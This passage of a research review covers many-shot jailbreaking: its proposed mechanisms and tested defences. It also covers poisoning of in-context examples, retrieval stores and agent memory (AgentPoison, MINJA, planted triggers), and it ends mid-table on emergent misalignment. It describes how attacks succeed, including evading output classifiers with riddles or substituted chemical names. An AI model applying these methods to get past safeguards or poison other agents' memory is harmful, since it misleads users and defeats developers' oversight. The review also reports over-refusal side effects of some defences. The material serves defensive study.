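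Other training methods may change more than the initial probabilities. In small models trained on synthetic data, modest fine-tuning on the favoured task mainly changed these probabilities, and larger models needed more of it. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, also changed the model's knowledge of the tasks, but it reduced the probability of correct examples even for the task it was supposed to favour.

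The team compared how well the Bayesian formula and three others fit the data. The table shows the typical error divided by the average observed value, so lower is better.

| Formula | Synthetic data, predicting from the first 5% of the curve | Seven chat models, fitted to the full data |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.114 | 0.164 |
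| Logistic | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian formula extrapolated best on synthetic data. On the chat models, which had 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, most differences were not statistically significant. A good fit therefore can't establish that models reason in a Bayesian way, and Arora and colleagues say they have not proved it.

### Predicting the turning point

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined the Bayesian account with direct changes to a model's internal state. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the residual stream. To make the vector, they subtracted the model's average state on one set of prompts from its average state on a contrasting set. Their formula for the log odds of a behaviour is

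$$\log o = b + a\,m + \gamma\,n^{1-s}$$

where $b$ represents the initial odds, $m$ is the strength of the steering, and $a$ and $\gamma$ set how much steering and examples count. The exponent $s$ makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. Turning these log odds into a probability gives an S-shaped curve: behaviour changes slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

Without steering, the behaviour becomes more likely than not once $n$ exceeds $(-b/\gamma)^{1/(1-s)}$. The invented figures below are the number of examples needed when $\gamma$ is 1.

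| Initial odds against the behaviour | Every example counts equally ($s=0$) | Later examples count less ($s=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 7 | 48 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 14 | 191 |

Lowering the initial probability therefore protects a model better if evidence accumulates slowly.

The team tested the formula on yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, with up to 128 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities and at 0.97 with the observed turning points. The team also tested it on Qwen and Gemma models of similar size and on a task with swapped sentiment labels.

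These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers fitted the formula without data from some steering strengths, so they tested its predictions for new strengths but not for longer prompts. They included the discount $s$ because earlier studies had found power laws, so the formula's agreement with those laws is not independent evidence. The discount is also a departure from ideal reasoning, since an ideal reasoner would give independent examples equal weight. Predicting a yes-or-no answer is also much easier than predicting whether a model will write a long harmful response.

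The steering results are stronger evidence for the drift account than the plots by Chen's team, because they come from an intervention. Pushing the model's state towards a persona reduced the number of examples needed, and pushing it away increased the number. Changing the representation can therefore partly replace examples, although this doesn't prove that examples act through the same change. Steering worked in only one or a few layers, and had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

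The Bayesian account would also explain why varied examples made Claude 2.0 write deceptive content when examples about discrimination alone did not. Examples on one topic suggest an assistant that misbehaves on that topic, while varied examples suggest one that will answer anything. This is plausible, but Anil's team did not test it.

### Attention moving away from the request

The remaining explanation is that the model refuses less because it attends less to the harmful request. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured the share of attention on the request when the model wrote its first token, and divided it by the share the request received when sent alone. A ratio of 0.3 means the jailbreak removed 70% of the request's share of attention. As one attack optimised a string of tokens placed after the request, the median ratio in Gemma2-9B fell from about 0.8 to 0.3.

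They also tested many-shot prompts, but with only eight examples, because longer prompts exceeded their computer's memory. They kept the number of examples fixed and replaced 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% or none of the text around the request with the placeholder "x". In all four models, restoring more of the text raised the success rate and lowered the share of attention on the request.

This design replaces text instead of removing it, which keeps the prompt at roughly the same length, so the request did not lose attention merely because the prompt had more tokens. But the experiment can't explain why 256 examples work better than eight. A long run of "x" is also an odd baseline, since repeating one token disrupts attention sinks.

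The evidence is again correlational. Attention could shift because the model is already preparing to comply, not because it failed to detect the harm. The measurements also cover every head in every layer, without identifying which heads detect harmful requests.

Hu and colleagues built a defence that concentrates the model's attention on a few tokens. They give two reasons why it might work. The model might attend to the request again and refuse it, or it might attend so strongly to the surrounding text that it misses the request and fails to answer it. The defence's results therefore can't settle why more examples defeat safety training.

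The topic results on Claude 2.0 count against this explanation for the same reason they count against prompt length alone. Lost attention could still contribute, especially in very long prompts.

### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations could be true together because they describe the attack at different levels. The Bayesian account describes what the model computes, while induction heads and function-vector heads may be parts of the mechanism that computes it. A head could combine evidence from the examples and change the model's representation of the request, which would appear as drift. The fine-tuning and Bayesian accounts might also describe the same process in different terms. Arora and colleagues note that researchers have described in-context learning in small models as Bayesian inference, as gradient descent, and as a set of algorithms that varies with the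 task and the model's size.

Repeating a single exchange many times can separate some of the mechanisms. In the toy model, averaging identical copies has no effect because there is no variation to remove, but each copy still reduces attention to the start token. An ideal reasoner would learn little from a copy, whereas Arora's formula treats each one as new evidence. Hundreds of copies did weaken refusals in experiments by Kim and colleagues, but their prompt also included an instruction to play a malicious role, so the test would need repeating without it.

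Testing the drift account requires reversing the drift. Researchers could give a model a full many-shot prompt, move its representation of the request back to where it was with no examples, and see whether the model refuses. Bigelow and colleagues came close to this experiment when they steered models away from a persona, but they did not use harmful requests.

The most direct test of the head-based accounts would be to ablate induction heads or function-vector heads and plot the NLL of harmful answers against the number of examples. If a group of heads combines the examples, ablating it should flatten the curve. If ablating it only raises the whole curve, those heads affect how readily the model complies but not how it learns from more examples. The experiment would need to ablate random heads for comparison, since any ablation can damage a model.

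Anil, Chen, Arora, Bigelow, Hu and their colleagues report no such test. The nearest evidence is Yin and Steinhardt's finding that function-vector heads mattered far more than induction heads for accuracy with ten harmless demonstrations. If that also holds for hundreds of harmful ones, a defence aimed at induction heads would leave most of the attack's effect in place. Researchers should run the same ablations on harmless tasks too. If the curves for harmful and harmless tasks flatten together, removing the heads would also take away much of the model's ability to learn from legitimate examples.

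## Defences against many-shot jailbreaking

A defence that raises the intercept of the power law only increases the number of examples an attacker needs for many-shot jailbreaking. Lowering the exponent is more effective, and at an exponent of zero a longer prompt does not help the attacker. Developers could also limit prompt length, but then their models could not read whole books or large programs.

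In their April 2024 preprint, Anil and colleagues hoped that researchers would develop a predictive theory of the attack and then use it to justify a defence. Few of the defences tested so far began with such a theory. Most apply general methods such as safety training, warnings and filters.

### Safety training on short attacks

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while Claude models went through ordinary safety training. The training used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from written examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from ratings of its own answers. Both made insults less likely when the prompt contained no examples, which raised the intercept. Neither reduced the exponent, so adding examples to the prompt helped the attacker as much as before.

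Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities more or less concentrated, which would change the negative log-likelihood (NLL) without making the model safer. To check whether this explained the change in the intercept, the team rescaled Claude 2.0's probabilities, but even the best rescaling moved the intercept far less than reinforcement learning had.

The team then trained models on the attack itself. Each prompt contained one to ten examples, covering every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, and the correct final answer was always harmless. In tests with up to 30 examples, the intercept rose again but the exponent barely changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts with Claude Instant, a smaller model, gave the same result at every share of many-shot prompts tested, up to half of the training mix.

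After enough supervised training, the model already gave harmless answers, so examples of them in the prompt no longer made them more likely, but examples of harmful answers still increased the chance of a harmful one. The model had learned to respond harmlessly to short attacks, but it still learned from the examples an attacker supplied.

Anil and colleagues doubt that a higher intercept will protect models for long, because an attacker can lower it again by adding another jailbreak. They recommend looking for defences that reduce the exponent or raise the floor $K$, which their training did not shift either.

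Developers routinely train models on known attacks, so this training required no knowledge of attention heads. The power law helped researchers decide what to measure. A test with ten examples would have made the trained models look much safer than they were.

### Fine-tuning on longer attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result from Anil's paper in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on attacks that ended with a refusal or a polite answer, and added ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's other abilities. Half of the attacks used the model's real role tags, and half used invented ones.

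| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Examples per attack in training | 1–10 | 8–65 |
| Examples per attack in testing | Up to 30 | Up to 48 |
| Supervised training data | Up to about 1.07 billion tokens | About 4,000 prompts |
| Exponent after training | Largely unchanged | Near zero or reversed on three of four tests |

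The next table gives the slopes that Ackerman and Panickssery measured, as the change in log NLL each time the number of examples doubles. A negative slope means more examples help the attacker. The first set of harmful requests and the insults came from the same sources as the training data, while the other two sets were new to the model.

| Defence | Harmful requests, set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Insults |
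|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role tags removed | −0.022 | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.011 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Both | −0.013 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Without any defence, the slope on the insult test was −0.013, so fine-tuning removed the effect of extra examples there. Two language models also judged the model's responses to the longest attacks (28 examples for set 3 and 48 for the others). They rated 54–79% of the original model's answers to harmful requests as appropriate, but only 3–4% of its answers on the insult test. After fine-tuning, they rated 96–100% of answers as appropriate on all four tests.

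Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the invented tags, without which the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The number of examples in the prompt may matter at least as much. Anil's team tested prompts three times as long as those used in training. Ackerman and Panickssery tested attacks no longer than those used in training, so their flat slope doesn't show what happens with longer attacks. The amount of training can't explain the difference in results, because Ackerman and Panickssery's 4,000 prompts, each fitting in 8,192 tokens, contain at most 33 million tokens, a small fraction of what Anil's team used.

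Fine-tuning did not completely flatten the slope on the first set of harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks would return there at about $2^8$ (256) examples, or about 32,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000 tokens, so the projected attack would fill about a quarter of its context window. Kim and colleagues used prompts of the full 128,000 tokens in their experiments. Ackerman and Panickssery described the attack as four times the window because they mistakenly gave the limit as 8,192 tokens, which is the limit of the earlier Llama 3 8B.

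The projection is very rough. It assumes that jailbreaks begin when the average NLL per token falls to about 1.0. Uncertainty in the slope alone means the fitted line could reach that value anywhere between about 200 and 2,200 examples. The threshold is also doubtful, because the original model's NLL with role tags removed was already slightly below 1.0 at 48 examples, and the model still answered 99% of the requests appropriately. Testing the fine-tuned model with several hundred examples would provide a direct measurement.

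Fine-tuning had mostly small side effects. On OR-Bench, a test that includes harmless requests that look harmful, the fine-tuned model refused fewer of the harmless requests and at least as many of the harmful ones. Ackerman and Panickssery tested in-context learning by giving the model up to 64 examples, without instructions, of translating strings of ones and zeros into "odds" and "evens". It did as well as the original model, which is encouraging but narrow evidence, since the training data also included artificial sequence tasks. In long ordinary conversations, both judges preferred the original model's answers, by 53% to 22% and 53% to 18%. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists.

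Other safety training has had larger side effects. Chen and colleagues tested MTSA and MUSE, two methods that train models against attacks spread over several turns, on the same Llama model. MTSA reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on HarmBench from 63.5% to 28.0%, and MUSE reduced it to 25.0%. MUSE also increased refusals of harmless requests on XSTest, another test of excessive caution, from 9% to 28%.

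### Removing role tags

A company that hosts a model can delete role tags from a user's text before the model reads it. An attacker can still label the fake turns in other ways, so Ackerman and Panickssery tested this defence against attacks that used randomly chosen substitute tags. With no further training, Llama answered 99–100% of the harmful requests appropriately, even after the longest attacks. It did much worse on the insult test, where one judge rated 27% of the answers appropriate and the other 46%. The slope on that test was the same as without the defence.

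Adding fine-tuning raised the insult figures to 98–99%. Compared with fine-tuning alone, the combination made harmful answers slightly less likely on three of the four tests, but it did not consistently flatten the slope further. Its main benefit is a higher intercept. Fine-tuning also protects openly released models, whose developers can't control how other people process the input.

Tag removal is unlikely to protect larger models as well. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small Llama model could not parse the unfamiliar tags. But Claude 2.0 could infer the speakers from the dialogue, and the attack did not weaken when Anil's team changed the labels.

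Evidence from other small models suggests that real tags strengthen the attack. Xhonneux (2024), in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, found that adding chat-template tokens made attacks with examples more successful on Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B. In Llama models, the examples made harmful output more likely, but the probability levelled off and the attack failed. This resembles a high floor $K$ in the power law and shows that the attack does not always keep improving with length.

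The idea of removing tags comes from the published design of chat templates. Research into the model's internals came later, and it mainly explains why a determined attacker can bypass the defence.

### Changing how the model represents the speaker

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried activation steering as a defence. They wanted the model to treat the fake assistant's words as text from a user who might be trying to trick it, not as its own earlier output. They used three steering vectors. The first came from their earlier work on how a Llama model recognises its own writing, the second from the difference between the model's internal states at user and assistant tags, and the third from the difference between its states on the text inside those tags.

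Steering did not work at any layer or strength tested. Weak interventions did not stop the attack, and stronger ones disrupted both the attack and the model's normal use of its context. Bigelow and colleagues had more success with steering, but on an easier test that used yes-or-no questions about personality.

Ackerman and Panickssery also added the vectors during fine-tuning, in case the model did not know how to interpret them. They gave the model preliminary exercises too, such as picking out the tokens in a random sequence that were marked with the assistant vector. The model learned this perfectly, but the skill did not help it refuse many-shot attacks. None of these versions reliably did better than fine-tuning alone.

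A simpler change to the training had a stronger effect. Ackerman and Panickssery normally trained the model only on the final, safe answer. When they also trained it to predict some of the fake assistant's answers, the slopes became much flatter. They found no harm to the model's behaviour in their tests, but abandoned the method because it might teach the model to produce the harmful answers it was predicting.

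### Warnings and refusal examples

Text added to the prompt can also protect a model without retraining it. Anil and colleagues put 20 harmful questions, each followed by a refusal, before a many-shot attack on Claude 2.0. With 205 harmful examples, this reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. They also tried putting a warning before the attack that the question might be a trick, and a short reminder after it. This reduced the rate to 2%, and the rate stayed low for attacks of every length they tested, from eight examples upwards.

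The paper's main text describes this experiment as using requests for deceptive content, but the appendix describes 256 requests from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended rate of 61% is closer to the four-category average at that length (59%) than to the rate for deceptive content alone (73%).

The team suggests that more refusal examples might work better, but considers a defence that has to grow with the attack impractical. The warning avoids this problem and is far more effective, though the experiment doesn't show whether the text before the attack or the text after it was responsible. The team did not measure how the warnings affected harmless requests. It reported success rates but no NLL curve for the defended model, so it is unclear whether the warning lowered the exponent or raised the intercept so much that 205 examples were not enough.

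Choosing refusal examples to suit each prompt seems to work better than using a fixed set. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a database of 50,000 harmful requests with refusals. For each new prompt, a search model finds the most similar requests. The system places these before the user's text, along with their refusals and an instruction to answer safely. The table shows the success rate of an attack with 50 harmful examples.

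| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 32.8% | 69.0% | 45.4% |
| Fixed refusal examples | 14.5% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 20.3% |
| Retrieved refusal examples | 0.5% | 14.0% | 7.8% | 7.4% |

Fixed examples worked much better here than in Anil's experiment. The attack was shorter than in Anil's and the models were different, so the results don't directly conflict. The retrieval test used only one attack length, so it could not measure the exponent.

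Developers can also update the database to counter a newly discovered attack by adding examples of it, with refusals, instead of retraining the model. After Chen, Wei and colleagues added 100 examples of each of three other attacks, average success rates fell to between 0% and 20.4%. However, with four retrieved examples, the time needed to run a standard knowledge test rose from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds, and the search model needed an extra 29 gigabytes of graphics memory.

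Both kinds of refusal example rely on in-context learning, as does the attack they counter. Their designers needed to know only that models imitate examples, not which attention heads are responsible.

### SafeEnd

SafeEnd, the defence by Chen and colleagues, adds a single fixed refusal example after the user's request. The example is a short request for help getting past security checks, followed by a one-line refusal. The table shows the success rate of many-shot attacks with and without SafeEnd, measured with LlamaGuard-3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

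| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 74.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 43.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

SafeEnd also reduced the success of PANDAS, the stronger many-shot attack, from 96.0% to 4.9% on AdvBench requests to Llama. Putting ten refusal examples in the prompt was far less effective against the ordinary attack, reducing its success on HarmBench from 63.5% to 55.0% in the same model. A filter that rejects improbable text reduced the ordinary attack's success only to 56.5%, probably because many-shot prompts consist of ordinary, fluent sentences.

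SafeEnd added only about 0.05 seconds to a query with 64 examples. Scores on seven tests of general ability and long-context reading fell in all four models, but never by more than 0.7 points. Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest and from 8.0% to 8.4% on OKTest, a similar test. Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% and from 1.6% to 3.2%, respectively. Chen and colleagues did not check whether a model could still learn a harmless task from hundreds of examples.

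With SafeEnd, success rates stayed at or below about 4% as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256. The exponent may be close to zero, but a large rise in the intercept would look the same when an attack rarely succeeds. Measuring the NLL of harmful answers would distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues could have measured it on the open models but reported only success rates.

Some details of the results need checking. The main table is supposed to show attacks with 32 examples, but according to the text, Llama's 63.5% came from 64 examples and Qwen's 39.5% from 256. The defended rates are also surprisingly uniform. For many-shot attacks and PANDAS, they are all between 3.5% and 4.9%, although the undefended rates range from 10% to 96%. For two other attacks that unfold over several turns, all 16 defended rates are exactly zero, including one that was 100% without the defence.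 An independent replication would be valuable.

More seriously, Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. The refusal example is fixed and published, so an attacker could write a prompt that tells the model how to treat any text that follows the request. The team recommends testing against attackers who adapt. Until someone does, the low success rates apply only to attacks designed without SafeEnd in mind.

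Chen and colleagues present SafeEnd as following from their theory that harmful examples act like temporary fine-tuning and make the representation of the request drift. The theory does not explain the most important design choice, where to put the safe example. Their equation adds the effects of the harmful and safe examples, so the order should make no difference. However, the safe example reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench to only 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt, compared with 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end.

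The drift theory also conflicts with how these models process text. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an example placed after the request cannot change the model's representation of the request. It can only affect later positions, including the one where the answer begins. A simpler explanation is that a refusal immediately before the answer strongly influences it. This explanation is incomplete, since the model still answers harmless requests, but it fits the position results better than the drift theory.

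SafeEnd therefore isn't a clear case of a mechanism leading to a defence. Wei and colleagues had already proposed refusal examples in 2023, and the idea of using only one came from earlier work on repairing fine-tuned models. The theory may have suggested combining the two ideas, but the evidence for putting the example at the end came from the position test.

### Classifiers outside the model

A developer can use a separate model to block harmful text and leave the attacked model unchanged. Anthropic built a system like this to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes its two classifiers, one that checks the user's prompt and another that checks the response as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and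 forbidden content. The examples included attacks, some of which used long prompts.

An output classifier reads only the response, so the attacker's examples cannot influence it directly. Hundreds of fake exchanges may cause the main model to comply, but the classifier can still detect the harmful answer and block it. This defence limits how much of the main model's harmful output reaches the user, but does not change the intercept or exponent of that model's power law.

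Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates, but their main results combine many kinds of attack. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power.

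Checking the response separately from the prompt created a new weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers got past the output classifier by making the model answer in riddles or replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. Such tricks can make the answers less useful. Two attacks that scattered the request through a long text and disguised the answer reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

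To catch disguised answers, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the response together with the prompt. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. That is about half the rate, but the counts are small, and at the earlier rate testers would have found about four. The new classifier is also exposed to the attacker's examples, which the earlier output classifier did not receive. The overall figures don't show whether hundreds of examples could mislead it.

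The new classifier used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so the team added a lighter classifier that screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the new one. Expert testers outside the reward programme still found universal jailbreaks for this two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The final version also uses linear probes, simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activations while it writes. This version uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier and flags only 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The probes rely on information in the model's activations about whether an exchange is harmful, and their designers did not need to know how the model copies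 from its context.

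## Poisoned examples in prompts, retrieval stores and agent memory

In example poisoning, an attacker tampers with the source of an application's examples, and the user is innocent, unlike in many-shot jailbreaking. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customer messages and stores past messages with their labels. A search model turns each new message into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and finds the stored messages with the most similar embeddings. The application puts these in the prompt as demonstrations, and the language model imitates them. By adding or editing a few records, an attacker can change the answer to an ordinary question without changing the question, the instructions or the model's weights.

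### Why a correct majority may not be enough

In an invented case, the application retrieves eight messages labelled "complaint" or "praise", and an attacker has swapped three of the labels. The correct labels win by five to three, but a model doesn't simply count votes. A rough version of the Bayesian account gives the log odds of the right answer as

$$\log o = b + \sum_{\text{correct}} w_i - \sum_{\text{flipped}} w_i$$

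where $b$ is the model's leaning towards the right answer without any examples, and $w_i$ is the influence of example $i$.

| Invented case | $b$ | Weight of each correct example | Weight of each flipped example | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples count equally | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 88% |
| The model has no prior leaning | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| The new message resembles the flipped ones | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 32% |
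| The same, but the model knows the task well | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 78% |

A majority of correct examples protects the answer only if the flipped examples don't carry much more weight than the others. An attacker who can guess the question can write records that resemble it. A large store doesn't protect the answer either, since the search model might return three flipped records from a store of 10,000.

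Models differ in how readily examples in a prompt override what they learned in training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that, in many model families, flipping more of the examples' labels lowered the accuracy of large models but not of small ones. Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although that training included none. Training that improves in-context learning can therefore also make a model easier to mislead with poisoned examples.

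*On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) found that in more realistic tasks, models usually followed their prior knowledge when it conflicted with the examples in the prompt. Flipped labels still affected nearly half of the predictions on one set of hotel reviews.

*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) gives evidence that wrong labels can do more than confuse a model: they can teach it the wrong rule. The researchers gave GPT-J up to 40 examples with consistently swapped labels. On most datasets, the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels grew with the number of examples, and the model's score for following the swapped rule doubled.

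*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that state-space models, which process text without attention, also learned swapped labels from examples, though attention-based models gained more from additional examples.

### Altered examples that lower accuracy

An attacker can do more damage by leaving the labels alone and changing the text. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, changed up to five words, characters or tokens in each example. Earlier research, including the work on function vectors, had located the model's representation of the task in its internal state at the last token, so they chose the changes that most disturbed that state.

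The table shows accuracy with five examples per prompt when the team had altered every example in the dataset.

| Model and task | Clean examples | Random labels | Synonyms swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews (2 labels) | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, news topics (4 labels) | 73.2% | 57.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4, film reviews | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4, news topics | 90.4% | 87.3% | 83.2% |

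GPT-4 suffered less, partly because the team had no access to its internals and used examples designed for Llama 2.

The Llama 2 results are strange because guessing would score about 50% on the reviews. A model at 18.5% is either systematically choosing the wrong label or writing something that isn't a label. Accuracy alone doesn't show which, and the difference matters because an application could catch an invalid label but not a wrong one.

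He and colleagues also poisoned only part of the review dataset. Accuracy fell by more than 7 percentage points when 10% of the examples were poisoned and by 15 points when 20% were. If each prompt draws five examples at random from a dataset that is 10% poisoned, about 41% of prompts contain at least one poisoned example, but fewer than 1% contain three or more. Most of the damage must therefore have come from prompts in which most examples were clean.

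### Correct labels with a planted trigger

A backdoor leaves a model working normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in the input. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) put one into a model's weights by fine-tuning. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) created one using only the prompt. They added a bland sentence about watching a film to some of the negative reviews among the examples and left every label correct. When a new review contained the same sentence, the model usually classified the review as negative.

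Across three classification tasks and five OPT models (open models from Meta with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters), the attack succeeded 95.0% of the time on average. With Falcon-180B, the largest model tested, it succeeded 86.6% of the time on film reviews. The success rate stayed above 90% once more than four examples contained the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. Checking the examples for wrong labels would not reveal the attack, because the model has learned a real pattern in them.

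In OPT-6.7B, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with the trigger at the end of each text, 36.2% with it at the beginning and 19.8% with it in random places. This may be because a trigger at the end comes just before the label, so a head that copies what followed a matching passage would copy the label. Zhao and colleagues did not look for such a head, so this explanation is untested.

The attacker must control the examples and get the trigger into the user's question. A second version of the attack changes the template around the examples and the question, so the user's question doesn't need to contain the trigger, but the attacker must control the application.

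### Steering every answer to one label

In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) made models give one chosen answer whatever the question. They used the model's gradients to find a few tokens to add to each example so that the model would call every review positive. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified negative film reviews.

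| Examples in the prompt, all altered | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.0% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 91.6% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 81.0% | 0.0% |

More examples helped the attacker, as in many-shot jailbreaking, but here eight were enough for complete control. The added tokens also worked with other sets of examples for the same task.

The attacker in this study is a company or person who publishes a model with its built-in examples. A dishonest publisher could already fine-tune a backdoor into the weights, so the attack adds little to what they can do. The attack is more worrying if the tokens also work on models the attacker can't inspect.

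### Agents that imitate their own records

An agent is a language model that plans a task and carries it out with tools. Many agents save a record of each task and, on later tasks, retrieve records of similar ones as demonstrations. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) divides attacks on this memory into two stages: getting a malicious record retrieved, and getting the model to imitate it.

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) mainly attacked retrieval, designing a trigger phrase that moves any question containing it close to the poisoned records in embedding space and away from clean ones. They added 20 poisoned records to a driving agent's store of 23,000, 4 to a general question-answering agent's store of 10,000, and 2 to a medical records agent's store of about 700. The paper puts the poisoned share below 0.1%, but for the medical agent it was nearly 0.3%.

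On average, every retrieved record was poisoned in 81.2% of tests, and the attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6%. The second figure measures the danger better, although the abstract reports a success rate above 80%. Even the lower figure may include failures that the attack didn't cause. In one test with Llama 3, the medical agent took the attacker's chosen action in 21.5% of cases, but the final effect was recorded in 65.6%. Without any attack, that agent got only 37.7% of its tasks right.

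Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an attacker can poison an agent's memory without direct access to the store. Their attack, MINJA, works through an ordinary user account on an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker asks questions about a chosen patient, product or term and includes a false reason to use a different one. The agent writes the misdirected reasoning itself and saves it. Over several questions, the attacker shortens the false reason until the stored question looks normal. A later user who mentions the same patient may receive another patient's record.

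The attack planted its record in 98.2% of attempts and misdirected 76.8% of victims' questions, averaged over six combinations of agent, model and dataset. However, a service with thousands of users would have a far larger memory than any tested. In most tests, the attacker asked 15 questions alongside 50 from ordinary users, so nearly a quarter of all questions were malicious. When the number of ordinary questions was raised from 25 to 100, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical dataset but barely changed on the shopping agent (98.9% to 97.8%).

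### What attackers can reach in practice

*AgentPoison* assumes that the attacker can write to the store and that the victim's question contains the trigger. The first assumption is realistic when an agent reads from Wikipedia or another public source, but getting the victim to type an artificial trigger phrase is much harder.

MINJA works without an artificial phrase, but only if users share a memory. Keeping each user's memory separate would block the attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account. Dong and colleagues cite a ChatGPT setting as an example of shared memory, but that setting lets OpenAI use conversations for training and does not put one user's memories into another's prompts.

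Work from 2026 has moved to a more plausible attack route, through the agent's tools. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls the attacker access assumed in earlier work impractical and studies false information that enters memory through tools. In the *MemoryDojo* benchmark (November 2026), the attacker can alter a tool's result in one session but not the user's requests, the system prompt or the memory software. The agent saves the poisoned content when the session ends and may retrieve it in a later one. Keeping users' memories separate doesn't prevent this, because the victim's own agent saves the content.

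| Attack | What the attacker must control | Trigger needed in the victim's question |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Part of the example dataset | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | The examples, and the template in one version | Yes, except in that version |
| Zhou and colleagues | The model and its built-in examples | No |
| *AgentPoison* | A few records in the store | Yes |
| MINJA | An ordinary account with shared memory | Only an ordinary name or term |
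| *MemoryDojo* | A tool's result | No |

*MemPoison* (2026) reports success rates of up to 95% against agents that save only selected facts, even though this selection might discard the poison. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which poison can enter memory and finds that agents designed to write and retrieve more aggressively are easier to exploit. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because these agents also make the most use of experience.

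### Narrow bad examples and broad misbehaviour

A few bad examples on one subject can change a model's answers on others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant offering reckless financial advice, then asked it 64 questions on other subjects. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The misalignment rate was 30.6% with the financial examples and 32.3% with examples of reckless advice about extreme sports. Both rates were about the same on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime.

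The next table shows how the rate changed with the number of examples, among answers coherent enough to score.

| Examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
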